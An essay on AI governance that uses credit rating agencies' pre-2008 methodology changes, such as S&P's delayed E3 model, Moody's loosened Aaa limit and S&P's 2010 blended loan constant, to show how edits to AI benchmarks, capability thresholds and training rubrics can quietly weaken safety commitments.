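# Governing changes to AI evaluation criteria: lessons from credit rating methodologies

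## What rating criteria and AI evaluation criteria are, and what counts as changing them

A credit rating is an opinion, in the form of a letter grade, on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts in full and on time. Private companies called credit rating agencies issue these grades for bonds that businesses, cities and national governments sell to investors. John Moody published the first ratings, for American railroad bonds, in 1909. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard and Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, now hold about 95 percent of the market. Each agency grades borrowers using a rating methodology, which is the set of principles, models, data and assumptions that agencies also call their criteria.

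When a rating agency revises its criteria, grades may change even though no borrower has done anything. Companies and researchers also write criteria for judging artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they can revise those criteria too. Lawmakers have worked for about twenty years on rules for rating agencies, including rules on how an agency may change a methodology. The rules for changing AI criteria are newer and less extensive.

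### What a rating is for

The usual scale runs from AAA at the top to D, for default. Grades of BBB- and above count as "investment grade" and anything lower as "speculative". The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the agencies registered with it, explains in *The ABCs of Credit Ratings* that a grade ranks borrowers by credit risk alone. A grade doesn't show whether a bond is a good buy at its price, and AAA bonds do sometimes default. A grade also doesn't stand for an exact probability. S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024) claims only that an AA bond is, in the agency's opinion, less likely to default than a BBB bond.

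Investors use ratings to screen bonds, and investment banks use them to set opening prices. A better rating usually means the bond's issuer pays less interest. Governments also use ratings in regulation. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, trace this to the 1930s, when US regulators began to forbid banks to buy bonds that the rating agencies called speculative. By the time the SEC (2007) issued its first regulations for the agencies, ratings helped to determine how much capital a securities firm had to hold against its bonds and which bonds a money market fund could buy.

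### From a pool of loans to a grade

A methodology for rating an ordinary company's bonds leaves much to judgement. Analysts study the accounts and question the management, and a committee votes on the rating. Ratings depend far more on models when the bonds' income comes from a pool of loans, such as several thousand mortgages.

The agency starts with the size of each loan relative to the value of the house, the borrower's credit score, and whether anyone checked the borrower's income. It uses records of past loans to estimate how often similar loans end in foreclosure and what share of the money the lender then loses. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss. The agency then simulates many possible paths for the economy and adds up the pool's losses in each, which gives a probability distribution for the pool's total loss, L.

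Meanwhile the bank that packages the loans cuts the pool into classes of bonds, or tranches, and ranks them. Losses fall on the lowest class until nothing of it is left, then on the class above. The share of the pool that can vanish before a given class loses a dollar is that class's credit enhancement, C. For each grade the agency tolerates some probability of default, p, and a class earns the grade if

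P(L > C) ≤ p.

Since p for AAA is tiny, C has to be large. (Moody's has traditionally looked to expected loss more than to the probability of default, but the logic is much the same.)

Some of the cushion can come from surplus interest, because borrowers pay more into the pool than bondholders receive. In an example from Moody's, the top class needed a cushion of 22.5 percent. Surplus interest supplied 9.25 points, so the lower classes had to supply only 13.25, and the remaining 86.75 percent of the pool could receive the top rating.

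So credit enhancement determines how much of a pool can be rated AAA, and that share can be surprisingly high. In 2006 Goldman Sachs packaged $881.5 million of subprime mortgages, loans to people with weak credit histories. S&P and Moody's gave 79 percent of the pool their highest rating.

In a hypothetical case, an agency assesses a $1,000 million mortgage pool, assumes a severe fall in house prices, and requires 20 percent credit enhancement for AAA, so the issuer can sell $800 million of AAA bonds. The agency then adopts a milder assumption, although the loans, borrowers and houses have not changed. The requirement drops to 15 percent, and another $50 million of bonds becomes AAA. If AAA bonds pay three percentage points less interest than the class those bonds came from, the issuer saves $1.5 million a year.

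### Three kinds of AI criteria

AI evaluation criteria are the tests, scoring rules and thresholds people use to judge a model. Public benchmarks are the most visible. A benchmark is a common set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that anyone can compare one model with another. For example, a benchmark might have 500 programming problems, and a model's score would be the percentage for which its code passes hidden checks.

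Capability thresholds are part of safety frameworks, the policies in which developers publish which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. A threshold might be the point at which a model could guide someone with an undergraduate degree in biology through making a dangerous virus. The developer commits to stronger safeguards if its model reaches that point. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, a study of who should audit advanced AI, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) urge developers to define such policies before an audit, with quantified scales and a predefined action for each result. Such a commitment does little to constrain a developer that can rewrite the scale after seeing the result.

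Developers use training criteria earlier, to shape the model itself. They score the model's answers and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The training criteria are the rubrics, reward signals and written principles behind those scores. A rubric for medical questions might award two points for telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and deduct one for needless jargon. If the developer drops the jargon penalty, an answer with needless jargon scores one point higher. If the developer then trains on the new scores, the next model writes differently, so changing training criteria changes the model as well as its scores. Rating criteria have a similar but milder effect in finance. Investment banks consult an agency's criteria, as S&P Global Ratings notes. A bank that knows the criteria can build its pool of assets to fit them.

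### The kinds of edit

Suppose an AI company tests a model with 100 questions on dangerous biology, of which 40 are about planning an experiment and 60 are about fixing one that has gone wrong. The model answers 30 of each kind correctly, so it scores 60 percent. The company's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards at a score of 60 percent or more. The examples below show how six kinds of edit could affect that result, each with a counterpart in credit rating.

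| Kind of edit | In a rating methodology | In the invented AI test | Stronger safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model or test | The agency replaces its formula for forecasting defaults | The company switches to a harder set of questions; the model scores 45 | No |
| Changed assumption or weight | The agency assumes a milder fall in house prices | Rescue questions count double; the score becomes 56 | No |
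| Moved threshold | The agency tolerates a higher probability of default for AAA | The line moves from 60 to 65 | No |
| Corrected error | The agency fixes a mistake in its cash-flow program | The answer key was wrong on four questions that the model had right; the score becomes 64 | Yes |
| Narrowed scope | The agency stops applying its mortgage criteria to loans on second homes | The framework now covers only models on public sale, and this one is for internal use | No |
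| Interpretation | The agency decides that "documented income" includes a borrower's own signed statement | Staff decide that "normal use" excludes web search; without search the model scores 52 | No |

The model is identical in every row, but the duty to add safeguards lapses in five of the six. Edits of the same kinds could also have made the outcome stricter, and the company may have had an excellent reason for any of them. For instance, a harder test is often a better test. But if the threshold stays at 60, making the test harder also makes the threshold more lenient, whether or not anyone intended that, because its wording is unchanged but a model needs more skill to reach 60.

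The size of an edit is better measured by its effect on results than by the number of words changed. A change is material if it is large enough to alter results or the decisions based on them, and the direct way to find out is to apply the old and new criteria to the same subjects and compare the results. This is fairly straightforward for a rating model but harder for AI models, because many of them answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and a difference of a few points on a hundred questions may be due to chance.

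Interpretations are the hardest changes to detect. An interpretation is a reading of existing criteria that the people in charge treat as outside the process for changing them, so there are no old and new texts to compare. Manual adjustments raise a similar problem. In 2008, SEC staff examined how the agencies had rated mortgage bonds, and the SEC reported that the agencies had not always disclosed significant aspects of the process. According to a trade press account, *SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS* (residential mortgage-backed securities), analysts had often made "out of model" adjustments to ratings. Investors could not have reproduced those adjusted ratings from the published criteria alone.

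Ratings also change when the borrower changes, for example by taking on debt or losing business to a competitor. A downgrade caused by new debt looks the same on the rating scale as one caused by new criteria. Similarly, if a benchmark keeps its name but its questions change, a higher score could come from a better model or from the new questions.

### The law on rating agencies

The main dates are these.

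- September 2006: the US Congress passed the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act. Until then SEC staff had decided by informal letter which agencies' ratings counted for regulatory purposes. The Act put a public register in place of the letters, and an agency on it is a nationally recognized statistical rating organization, or NRSRO.
- September 2009: the European Union adopted its own regulation of rating agencies.
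- July 2010: after the financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act and ordered the SEC to write further rules for NRSROs.
- May 2013: the EU amended its regulation, with stricter duties for agencies that change a methodology.
- September 2014: the SEC published its final rules under Dodd-Frank as *Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2014). The new rule on methodologies took effect in June 2015.

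In the United States, the 2006 Act forbids the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the procedures and methodologies behind them, and the SEC still tells investors about this limit. The 2014 rules therefore cover how an agency handles its methodology, such as who approves a change and what the agency must publish, and leave the methodology's content to the agency.

It is debatable whether that is a model for AI or a warning. In its favour, a regulator could adopt such rules without deciding what makes a good benchmark or a correct danger threshold, which experts disagree about. Clark and Hadfield, however, count the restriction, together with the agencies' long protection from lawsuits, as part of a general lack of oversight. They conclude that private evaluators without a strong public overseer may end up competing by lowering their standards.

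### How far the comparison holds

Credit ratings and AI evaluations are comparable in how people rely on them. People who have never read a methodology act on its results, and a change to it affects all of them at once. A business that chooses a model from a table of benchmark scores is in the same position as a pension fund buying AAA bonds, and so is an official who is reassured by a developer's statement that its model stayed below a threshold.

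In both fields, the people who set the criteria often have a stake in the results. The large rating agencies earn their fees from the issuers they grade. Stein and colleagues sort possible AI auditors by their distance from the developer: the developer's own staff, outsiders whom the developer selects or pays, and independent outsiders such as public bodies. A rating agency corresponds to an outsider paid by the developer. But when a developer writes its own thresholds and tests its own models, no outsider is involved, and this is the normal arrangement for training criteria. This conflict of interest is sharper than any in the rating business, where issuers never wrote the methodology. The Boeing 737 MAX, another of Clark and Hadfield's cautionary cases, is a closer parallel, because the US aviation regulator had left much of the aircraft's safety certification to Boeing's own employees.

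The comparison is weaker on outcomes, because a rating predicts default, and people can count defaults afterwards. KBRA, one of the smaller agencies, reports that 153 of the 48,123 ratings it assigned between 2011 and 2025 ended in default, and 90 of those were initially rated below investment grade. S&P Global Ratings uses its own default studies to recalibrate its criteria.

This advantage is limited. The SEC points out that there is no agreed method for measuring the accuracy of ratings, and defaults at the top of the scale are too rare to be a good measure of it. Between 1983 and 2006, about seven in 10,000 of Moody's investment-grade ratings ended in default within a year. A year with three or eleven defaults per 10,000 might be luck. Ratings of mortgage bonds are even harder to check, because the bonds all depend on the same housing market and can look safe for years and then fail together.

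Even so, a rating agency eventually learns whether borrowers default, while many AI criteria have no later outcome to check against. If a developer sets a threshold for help with biological weapons and its safeguards work, the absence of harm doesn't show whether the threshold was needlessly strict. No later event shows whether a medical rubric put the right weight on plain language. There are exceptions, such as forecasting tests, which can be scored against what happens. Without an outcome, an outsider judging whether an edit was justified has little to go on except the reasons the editor gave at the time and a comparison of results under the old and new versions. Records of both therefore seem to matter more in AI than in finance.

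AI criteria also have to change faster than rating criteria. Rating criteria need updating too, because an agency that kept its AAA requirement fixed while the housing market weakened would give AAA grades to increasingly risky bonds. But AI models change faster than mortgages. Developers can exhaust a benchmark soon after it appears, and auditors face what Stein and colleagues describe as an expanding list of dangerous capabilities. The SEC's rule on methodologies took effect nearly five years after the Dodd-Frank Act. A control that froze AI criteria for even a fraction of that time would leave evaluators using tests that every new model passes, and would delay urgent corrections as well as self-serving changes.

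## How issuer payment and competition shaped rating criteria before 2008

For about sixty years after John Moody published his first ratings, investors paid for ratings by subscription, so an agency lost income if subscribers stopped finding its ratings useful. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, agencies began to charge bond issuers instead, an arrangement called issuer pays. Bush's *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* (2022) reports that by 2011 this arrangement accounted for 99 percent of outstanding ratings from agencies registered in the United States. A few small agencies still charge investors.

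The agencies had a respectable reason for charging issuers instead of subscribers. People who had not paid could use a grade once it was published, and photocopying made this easy. Subscriptions no longer covered the cost of analysing a larger and more complicated bond market. Issuers were willing to pay for a grade that everyone could see, because investors offer more for a bond they understand. Issuers could also give the agency confidential figures that subscribers could not. Bush considers the change both a major innovation and the root cause of the conflict of interest that followed. The agency works for the benefit of investors, but the issuer hires it and can replace it.

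### Why mortgage bonds made the conflict worse

The conflict seemed manageable for about thirty years. An ordinary company sells bonds only now and then, so an agency that offends one such client loses little. An agency had more to lose with mortgage bonds and collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). To create a CDO, a bank gathers bonds, often the lower classes from a hundred or so mortgage pools, and divides the combined pool into new classes, many of which again receive high grades. A small number of investment banks arranged most mortgage bond and CDO deals, so a bank that disliked one grade could take dozens of later deals elsewhere.

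The work was also lucrative. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a collection of hearing exhibits from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reports that an agency charged between $50,000 and more than $1 million to rate a deal. S&P's revenue from structured finance (bonds backed by pools of assets) rose from $184 million in 2002 to $561 million in 2007, or from 36 to 48 percent of its ratings revenue. Moody's rated about 45 CDOs in 2002 and more than 360 in 2006.

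Managers at both agencies tracked their share of this market. The subcommittee's 2011 final report, also called *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, quotes a Moody's executive praising a team in 2003 for rating 96 percent of the deals in its field, against a target of 95 percent. Eric Kolchinsky, who ran the Moody's business that rated subprime CDOs, told the subcommittee that managers had to justify "missing" deals if their share fell by even a few points. In October 2007, when Moody's was downgrading CDOs every day, its CDO managers were asked by email why their share of deals had slipped to 94 percent.

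### From a lost deal to a changed criterion

A bank usually approached an agency before the bank had finished designing a bond. The bank sent data on the loans, an analyst ran the agency's model, and the agency told the bank how much credit enhancement each grade would need. The bank could then argue, rearrange the pool or ask another agency. It could also refuse to let the agency publish a finished rating. Asking several agencies for their provisional views and hiring the agency with the most favourable one is called ratings shopping, and senior managers from Moody's and S&P confirmed to the subcommittee that banks did it.

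Shopping can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose a mortgage pool really needs 20 percent credit enhancement for AAA. Each agency's estimate is off by a random amount, too high as often as too low, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A bank that asks one agency will hear 20 percent on average. If it asks n agencies and hires the one with the lowest requirement, it will on average get a requirement of

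20 − 3k percent,

where k is about 0.56 for two agencies and 0.85 for three, if the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution. The requirement falls to 18.3 percent with two agencies and 17.5 percent with three. On a $1,000 million pool, asking three agencies turns an extra $25 million of bonds into AAA bonds, and nobody has touched a methodology.

An agency that keeps losing business to more lenient rivals can win it back by lowering its own requirements. Economists call this catering, and it matters more than ratings shopping for the control of criteria because it changes the methodology for every later deal. Most CDO bonds carried two or three ratings, yet they failed in large numbers. If shopping were the only problem, bonds rated AAA by two agencies should have been safer than bonds rated AAA by one, since the second agency might have objected. The agencies may all have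 been lenient for commercial reasons or made the same mistake.

Internal emails show that competition for deals led rating agency staff to consider changing their criteria. In May 2004 S&P lost a large mortgage deal from the Japanese bank Mizuho because it had asked for at least 10 percent more credit support than Moody's. The employee who reported the loss wrote that nothing could bring the deal back, but that S&P had to "address this now in preparation for the future deals." Three months later, S&P staff arranged a meeting to discuss adjusting the criteria for CDOs of real estate assets, citing "the ongoing threat of losing deals." At Moody's, a banker from Chase complained in February 2007 that a deal would be rated three notches (steps on the rating scale) lower than at another agency. A Moody's manager replied that a colleague was looking into adjustments to his methodology that should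 help.

Such emails don't prove that every adjustment was wrong. A competitor's lower requirement could be a sign that an agency's own model is too strict, and a sensible analyst would check. But banks complained only when they thought requirements were too strict, so an agency that re-examined its criteria after each complaint would notice where it had been too cautious but not where it had been too optimistic.

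### How S&P delayed and softened its models

The best-documented case is S&P's major revision of CDO Evaluator, the program it used to rate CDOs. The program ran 100,000 simulations of how the bonds in a pool might default. S&P began the revision in 2004 and later agreed to an account of it in the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts* (2015), part of a settlement with the US government.

The head of the CDO group set goals for the new version before it existed. He wanted it to have little effect on CDOs that held speculative-grade assets, where S&P already had good business. For investment-grade deals, he wanted ratings two or three notches higher, to raise S&P's market share in synthetic CDOs, which track the performance of bonds without owning them. When a senior analyst proposed updates that would have lost S&P business, the group head objected. In May 2004 he directed staff to test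 a table of default rates with customers, and he later said he did so partly for business reasons. S&P did not adopt the table.

By July 2005 the revision, called E3, was nearly ready, and S&P showed it to several investment banks. One replied that the existing version gave better ratings than any other agency on certain weaker pools, that S&P would lose this advantage with E3, and that Moody's and Fitch could already give better ratings than E3 on the stronger pools. The manager then in charge of CDOs told her superior that S&P had "toned down and slowed down" the rollout. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, S&P took more than a year to put E3 into use. An argument about whether to apply it to existing CDOs caused part of the delay.

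Competition also affected S&P's mortgage model, LEVELS. In March 2005 a research director at S&P wrote that version 6.0 could have come out months earlier if staff had not had to "massage" the figures for subprime and Alt-A loans to protect the agency's market share. (Alt-A loans fall between prime and subprime, and many had incomplete documents.) The same exchange shows that staff already knew from tests that the protection behind some of the lower grades was inadequate. The director objected to the practice and warned in another email that "screwing with criteria" to win a deal put the whole company at risk.

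Banks' protests did not always succeed. In May 2006 a banker at UBS heard that S&P was about to get stricter on homes with a hidden second mortgage, and warned that UBS might use only Moody's and Fitch. S&P went ahead anyway, and in July 2006 it raised the loss protection it required for subprime bonds by about 40 percent. This change suggests that commercial pressure did not fully control the criteria.

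But S&P applied the stricter model only to new bonds. Moody's had raised its requirements by about 30 percent between 2003 and 2006, and it also did not apply the change to older bonds. Both agencies told the subcommittee that payment records were a better guide to old bonds than a model. Several S&P managers and analysts gave investigators other reasons: a shortage of staff and a fear of disrupting the market. Banks also had advance notice of the new model, and a CDO trader passed on a theory that they had put poor loans into deals in late June 2006, just before the new criteria took effect.

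Leaving criteria unchanged can also be a commercial decision. On 7 February 2007, the S&P staff who monitored existing mortgage bonds recommended a public warning on the lower classes of about 30 deals. A committee that included people from the group rating new bonds cut this to 18 classes from 11 deals. The head of the monitoring group wrote that she was fine with the outcome, although colleagues recalled her complaining regularly that executives held back downgrades for business reasons. S&P kept rating CDOs full of subprime bonds without adjusting its CDO criteria for the downgrades its own analysts expected. This continued until 10 July, when it put 612 classes under review and announced tougher criteria.

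S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle the claims over these ratings. Half went to the US Justice Department and half to 19 states and the District of Columbia, according to National Mortgage Professional's *S&P Announces $1.37 Billion Settlement With U.S. Justice Department* (2015). The settlement did not require S&P to admit wrongdoing, as PBS noted, but S&P accepted the statement of facts, so the history of E3 rests on more than accusations.

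### How Moody's changed its top grade

Moody's changed a threshold. It published a maximum expected loss for each grade, and a bond was supposed to earn Aaa (Moody's spelling of AAA) only if its expected loss was no higher than the maximum for that grade.

According to the Justice Department, which announced a settlement with Moody's in 2017, Moody's began using a more lenient limit than its published maximum for certain Aaa CDO bonds in 2004. It authorised this practice for all Aaa CDO bonds in 2005, and in 2006 it extended the practice, or an even more lenient standard, to all Aaa structured finance. Moody's did not tell the general market about any of these decisions, although many of the banks that arranged the deals knew. Investors who read the published methodology would have thought that the Aaa standard had not changed since 2003.

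The settlement also covered a tool that Moody's had used since 2001 for mortgage bonds. Moody's designed it to reproduce an older model's grades. The tool did not calculate expected loss for bonds below Aaa, although Moody's told the public that its ratings mainly addressed expected loss. In October 2007 a senior manager called this the biggest issue of the day, because a colleague's first check had found the ratings four notches off.

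Moody's agreed to pay nearly $864 million, of which $437.5 million was a federal civil penalty and the rest went to 21 states and the District of Columbia. Moody's (2017) stressed in its announcement that the agreement contained no finding of a violation of law, but the Justice Department's summary lists the change to the Aaa standard among the facts Moody's acknowledged.

### Exceptions and convenient corrections

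Agencies could also waive a criterion without changing it. In June 2007 a Moody's analyst told a bank that the criterion in question was published but that the agency would make an exception "for this deal only." Bankers remembered such exceptions and asked for them again. In August 2006 a Morgan Stanley banker cited an earlier period in which S&P had let banks choose between two versions of its CDO model, and asked S&P to allow that choice again. Once enough banks could cite an exception, it was in effect a new criterion that investors could not read.

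The CDO Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1 shows how hard it is to judge such decisions from outside. In April 2007, S&P's analysts tried many ways to get its lowest-rated class through their cash-flow model at BBB, but it kept failing by one hundredth of a percentage point. After another day's work, an analyst reported that they had found a mistake in the model that was "more punitive than necessary," and the class now passed. S&P gave investment-grade ratings to all but one of the nine classes, and by January 2010 it had cut all nine to D.

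The analysts went looking for a mistake because the deal had failed. The mistake they found may have been real, and fixing a real mistake is good practice, but nobody would have looked as hard for one that had favoured the bank. If staff look for errors only after unwelcome results, even valid corrections will push the results upwards.

### Measuring departures from the models

Emails can show why somebody changed a rating, but they are a poor guide to how much ratings changed overall. Finance professors John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang tried to measure this in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012). For each of 916 CDOs, they compared the share that qualified for AAA under a leading agency's main model with the share the agency actually rated AAA. They treated the difference as an adjustment made outside the model.

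The adjustments were mostly generous. They added AAA bonds worth 12.1 percent of the average CDO, a figure Bush also cites, or about $60 million on a $500 million deal. The adjustments were larger where the model had allowed a smaller AAA share, and the usual features of a deal did little to explain them. CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. This weakens the defence that analysts were using their judgement to correct a crude model, since good judgement should have made the ratings more accurate.

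Griffin and Tang also found that the agency departed from its default threshold. Before April 2007, about 91 percent of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA. Counting both departures, they concluded that the average AAA class had roughly the protection that the agency's rules required for BBB.

The study compares ratings with the results of the agency's own model, which makes it persuasive about consistency. The comparison does not depend on hindsight about house prices, because the agency had the model's results at the time. But it can't show what grades the bonds deserved, because the model was itself too optimistic. It also can't show why analysts made adjustments, since an adjustment to please a bank looks the same in the data as one made out of misplaced confidence.

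### Honest error, regulation and reputation

Much of the failure would probably have happened even without commercial pressure. The models used loan records mostly from the mid-1990s onwards, when house prices were rising, and subprime loans were too new to have a long history. While prices rose, borrowers in difficulty could sell their homes or refinance, so the records made risky loans look safer than they were. Some mistakes were accidental, such as the coding error that led Moody's to overrate a group of complex debt products.

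The assumption about defaults happening together was especially damaging. If two bonds each have a 10 percent chance of default, a CDO class that loses money only if both fail has a 1 percent chance of a loss when the bonds are independent, but a 10 percent chance when they always fail together. Richard Gugliada, a former head of S&P's CDO group, told the subcommittee that S&P had put the figure for mortgage bonds defaulting together at 40 out of 100. Judging by the crisis, 80 or 90 would have been closer. No one had seen a nationwide fall in house prices with so many subprime loans outstanding, so an honest analyst could have chosen 40.

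The lack of data was partly a choice, though. Moody's generally bought no new loan data for its mortgage model between 2002 and 2006, while its income from mortgage bonds rose sharply. S&P did buy data, including records of about 640,000 loans in 2002. The data predicted fewer defaults on adjustable-rate loans than on fixed-rate ones, but S&P judged this implausible and left it out of the model. Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, said that its analysts had developed better methods that management did not pay to put into use. His explanation suggests that too little competition can also leave a bad methodology in place, because S&P already rated about 92 percent of the mortgage market and a better model would have brought in no extra revenue.

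Regulation also helps to explain why poor ratings kept selling. Banks, insurers and pension funds had to hold highly rated bonds, so they needed the grade whether or not they trusted it. Bradshaw (2021), in the law review article *Credit Rating Agencies*, describes ratings as a licence that gave access to the market, and notes that the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that major firms and investors had "blindly relied" on the agencies. Regulation explains the timing less well, because US regulators had been using ratings since the 1930s, and it cannot explain why a manager at S&P wanted CDO grades to rise by two or three notches rather than fall.

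The agencies traditionally answered these concerns by pointing to their need to protect their reputations. An agency that sells inflated grades should lose investors' trust, and then issuers would have no reason to pay for its opinion. In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), the economists Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro modeled competing agencies mathematically to see when this check works. Each agency weighs the fee from a flattering grade against the future business it would lose if a default exposed it. In a boom, inflating grades is more profitable because fees are high, defaults are rare and more investors take grades at face value. Competition can increase inflation in their model, because an issuer that can approach two agencies has two chances of a flattering grade.

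The model fits what happened, although it was built after the event and other theories fit as well. Moody's chief credit officer reached a similar view in October 2007, when he wrote that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends." Damage to their reputations did eventually hurt the agencies, and shares in Moody's and in S&P's parent company fell by nearly 70 percent between January 2007 and January 2009. But the losses came years after the decisions that caused them, and they fell on shareholders more than on the managers who had met their targets. Even after these losses, S&P loosened a calculation for commercial mortgage bonds in 2010 and 2011.

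No one has measured how much of the ratings inflation came from commercial motives and how much from error, and it may not be possible. Investigators looking for misconduct selected the emails from millions of pages, so the emails show that commercial motives affected particular decisions, but not how often. The two causes are also hard to separate because, if the evidence supports either a correlation of 40 or one of 80, an analyst whose employer gains from the lower figure may choose it in good faith.

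Some decisions are easier to classify because thin data on house prices can't explain them. Moody's changed its Aaa standard, which was a limit on acceptable loss and not a forecast. S&P slowed the release of E3, a finished model, after a bank complained about lost business. But releasing E3 promptly would not have saved S&P's ratings. E3 still assumed far too little correlation, and some of its correlation assumptions were inconsistent. In March 2006 an outside investment manager pointed out that E3 treated two companies in the same region as more likely to default together if they were in different industries than if they were in the same one. S&P's staff already knew this and had decided to fix it in the next criteria update.

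## How Standard and Poor's changed its commercial mortgage criteria in 2010 and 2011

Commercial mortgage bonds are backed by loans on shops, offices, hotels, warehouses and apartment buildings. S&P tightened its criteria for these bonds in 2009, and when the market revived in 2010 it lost some deals to agencies that asked for less credit enhancement. In December 2010 its analysts began to calculate one figure differently, which made higher ratings easier to get, but S&P did not tell investors until July 2011. The SEC later took the manager responsible to a hearing with 18 witnesses. Their testimony shows how people in an agency could alter the criteria used for all new deals without calling it a change.

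### The coverage ratio and the 2009 criteria

S&P calculated the debt service coverage ratio, which is a property's yearly cash flow divided by the yearly payments on its loan. A ratio of 1.2 means that the property earns 120 percent of what the borrower owes each year. S&P worked out the payments by multiplying the loan balance by a loan constant, a percentage that covers both interest and repayment of principal. The loan contract determines the actual constant, but an analyst can use a higher, "stressed" constant to estimate how the loan would fare in hard times.

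*Initial Decision* (2017), by James Grimes, the SEC administrative law judge who heard the case, describes how S&P's model used these ratios to predict defaults. The model counted a loan as defaulting during its term if coverage fell below 1.0 and the loan-to-value ratio was above 100 percent. If the loan-to-value ratio was between 90 and 100 percent, the loan defaulted when coverage was below that ratio. The model tested surviving loans again at maturity, and they failed if they would still exceed the property's value. The more defaults the model predicted, the more credit enhancement S&P required.

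The 2009 criteria were part of an attempt to restore trust in S&P's ratings. Mark Adelson, who joined as chief credit officer in 2008, thought credit enhancement had been shrinking for years. He wanted criteria clear enough for an outside analyst to come within one notch of S&P's rating at least half the time. After historical research, he concluded that a standard deal needed 19 percent credit enhancement for a AAA rating.

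S&P published a proposal with a 20 percent level and asked for comments. The response was hostile, and one complaint called the level "arbitrary and irresponsible." Banks that sold the bonds had a reason to object, but some buyers objected too. Marc Peterson, who ran a commercial mortgage bond team at Principal Real Estate Investors, testified that he found the changes arbitrary and too conservative. S&P published the final criteria on 26 June 2009 with a level of 19 percent for a typical pool. It kept the proposed loan constants, listed in a table that staff came to call Table 1: 8.25 percent for retail and office buildings, 7.75 percent for apartments, 8.5 percent for industrial buildings and 10 percent for hotels.

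The critics had reason to call at least the constants arbitrary. Eric Thompson, who ran the group that monitored existing bonds, recalled that the criteria committee wrote some numbers on a whiteboard, revised a few and adopted the result. The minutes record no data supporting the numbers and no vote on them. An earlier set of minutes has different figures, with 8 percent for everything except hotels. Grimes concluded that the committee had chosen the constants ad hoc, because they seemed about right.

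The choice of constant can determine whether a loan defaults in the model. In an invented example, a shopping centre has a $10 million loan and a yearly cash flow of $780,000. The loan-to-value ratio is 105 percent and the actual constant is 6.5 percent.

| Constant | Yearly payments | Coverage | Does the model predict a default during the term? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1: 8.25% | $825,000 | 0.95 | Yes |
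| Average of the two: 7.375% | $737,500 | 1.06 | No |
| Actual: 6.5% | $650,000 | 1.20 | No |

Averaging the constants removes the predicted default, but the loan must still pass the test at maturity. To pass if the property keeps its value of about $9.5 million, the borrower has to repay nearly $500,000 of principal by then. That is likely on a ten-year loan at 5 percent interest, because $150,000 of the first year's payments would go to principal.

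### Two decisions that S&P did not publish

In the 2009 criteria, which Adelson called "lousy" at the hearing, S&P did not explain how analysts should use Table 1. It presented the table as a description of an "archetypical pool" of 100 loans, a benchmark for comparison with real pools. Before 2009 its analysts had used actual constants. A worked example elsewhere in the criteria, for a suburban office building, implies a constant of 7.983 percent rather than the 8.25 percent in Table 1. The glossary defines coverage by the "scheduled" payments on a loan, which also suggests actual constants.

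Senior staff met at the end of July 2009 and decided that analysts should use Table 1 in both default tests. Apparently nobody took notes. No one from the group that rated new bonds attended, and some of its analysts learned of the decision only later, one of them by looking at the model. In March 2010 the criteria committee added that analysts should use the actual constant if it was higher than the one in Table 1, which it rarely was. S&P did not publish either decision.

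S&P gave investors some indication of the practice in June 2010, when it published a commentary on a JP Morgan deal it had not been hired to rate. It explained there that it tested loans with stressed constants, such as 8.25 percent for retail and office buildings. A careful reader would then have expected S&P to use Table 1 constants in later ratings.

### The switch to an average

By the autumn of 2010 several analysts thought that Table 1 gave unreasonable results. Almost all the loans had fixed interest rates, so a recession would not raise the borrower's payments. The analysts had already reduced each property's expected cash flow to allow for bad times, so using a stressed constant as well stressed both halves of the ratio. David Henschke, one of the analysts, testified that the models were predicting that every loan would default during its term. He thought a higher rate made sense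 only at maturity, when the borrower would have to refinance at a rate nobody could predict.

This is a serious argument for using actual constants during the loan's term, but the group chose an average. Grimes accepted that there might be no explanation for weights of 50/50 instead of, say, 60/40. He replied that the constants in Table 1 were no less arbitrary, and that the average at least had some connection to the real loans. The next spring another analyst, James Digney, proposed using actual constants for the term, together with a stricter test at maturity.

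Barbara Duka ran the group that rated new commercial mortgage bonds. In November 2010 she listed "more conservative criteria" among her group's challenges and noted that they could affect the business. On 13 December she and Thompson reported three lost deals, two of them because of S&P's criteria.

The next day they met Francis Parisi, who was in charge of criteria for structured finance. Their accounts of the meeting differ:

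- Parisi remembered a question about a single deal from Freddie Mac, a government-backed mortgage company whose loans were unusually sound. He denied approving anything.
- Thompson remembered a short, general conversation in which Parisi was open to other constants.
- Duka testified that she showed Parisi a spreadsheet comparing the constants, and that he agreed to the average for new deals generally.

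None of them wrote a record of the meeting. In the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2015) against Duka, enforcement staff alleged that at S&P's holiday party the evening before, she and one or two colleagues had pressed a criteria officer who had started work that day, and that he had demurred.

All three people at the meeting did agree that Parisi had required the analysts to document any use of other constants, both in the internal record of each rating and in the presale report, the public document in which S&P explained its preliminary ratings to investors. The model soon used the average of the actual and Table 1 constants, which staff called the blended constant, unless the actual constant was higher.

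### Why staff could call it an interpretation

S&P had a five-step process for changing criteria, but its guidelines exempted interpretations of the criteria in "a particular circumstance". Adelson and Parisi both testified that this exemption covered one-off cases, so using a new constant for every deal would be a criteria change. But Adelson conceded that his staff learned of his narrow reading only later. The guidelines also let a criteria officer decide what counted as an interpretation, and Parisi was still the acting criteria officer for commercial mortgages on 14 December.

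Duka could also cite as precedent the decisions of July 2009 and March 2010, which applied to all deals and which S&P had handled informally. If staff could adopt Table 1 by interpretation, it seems odd that they needed a formal process to move partly away from it.

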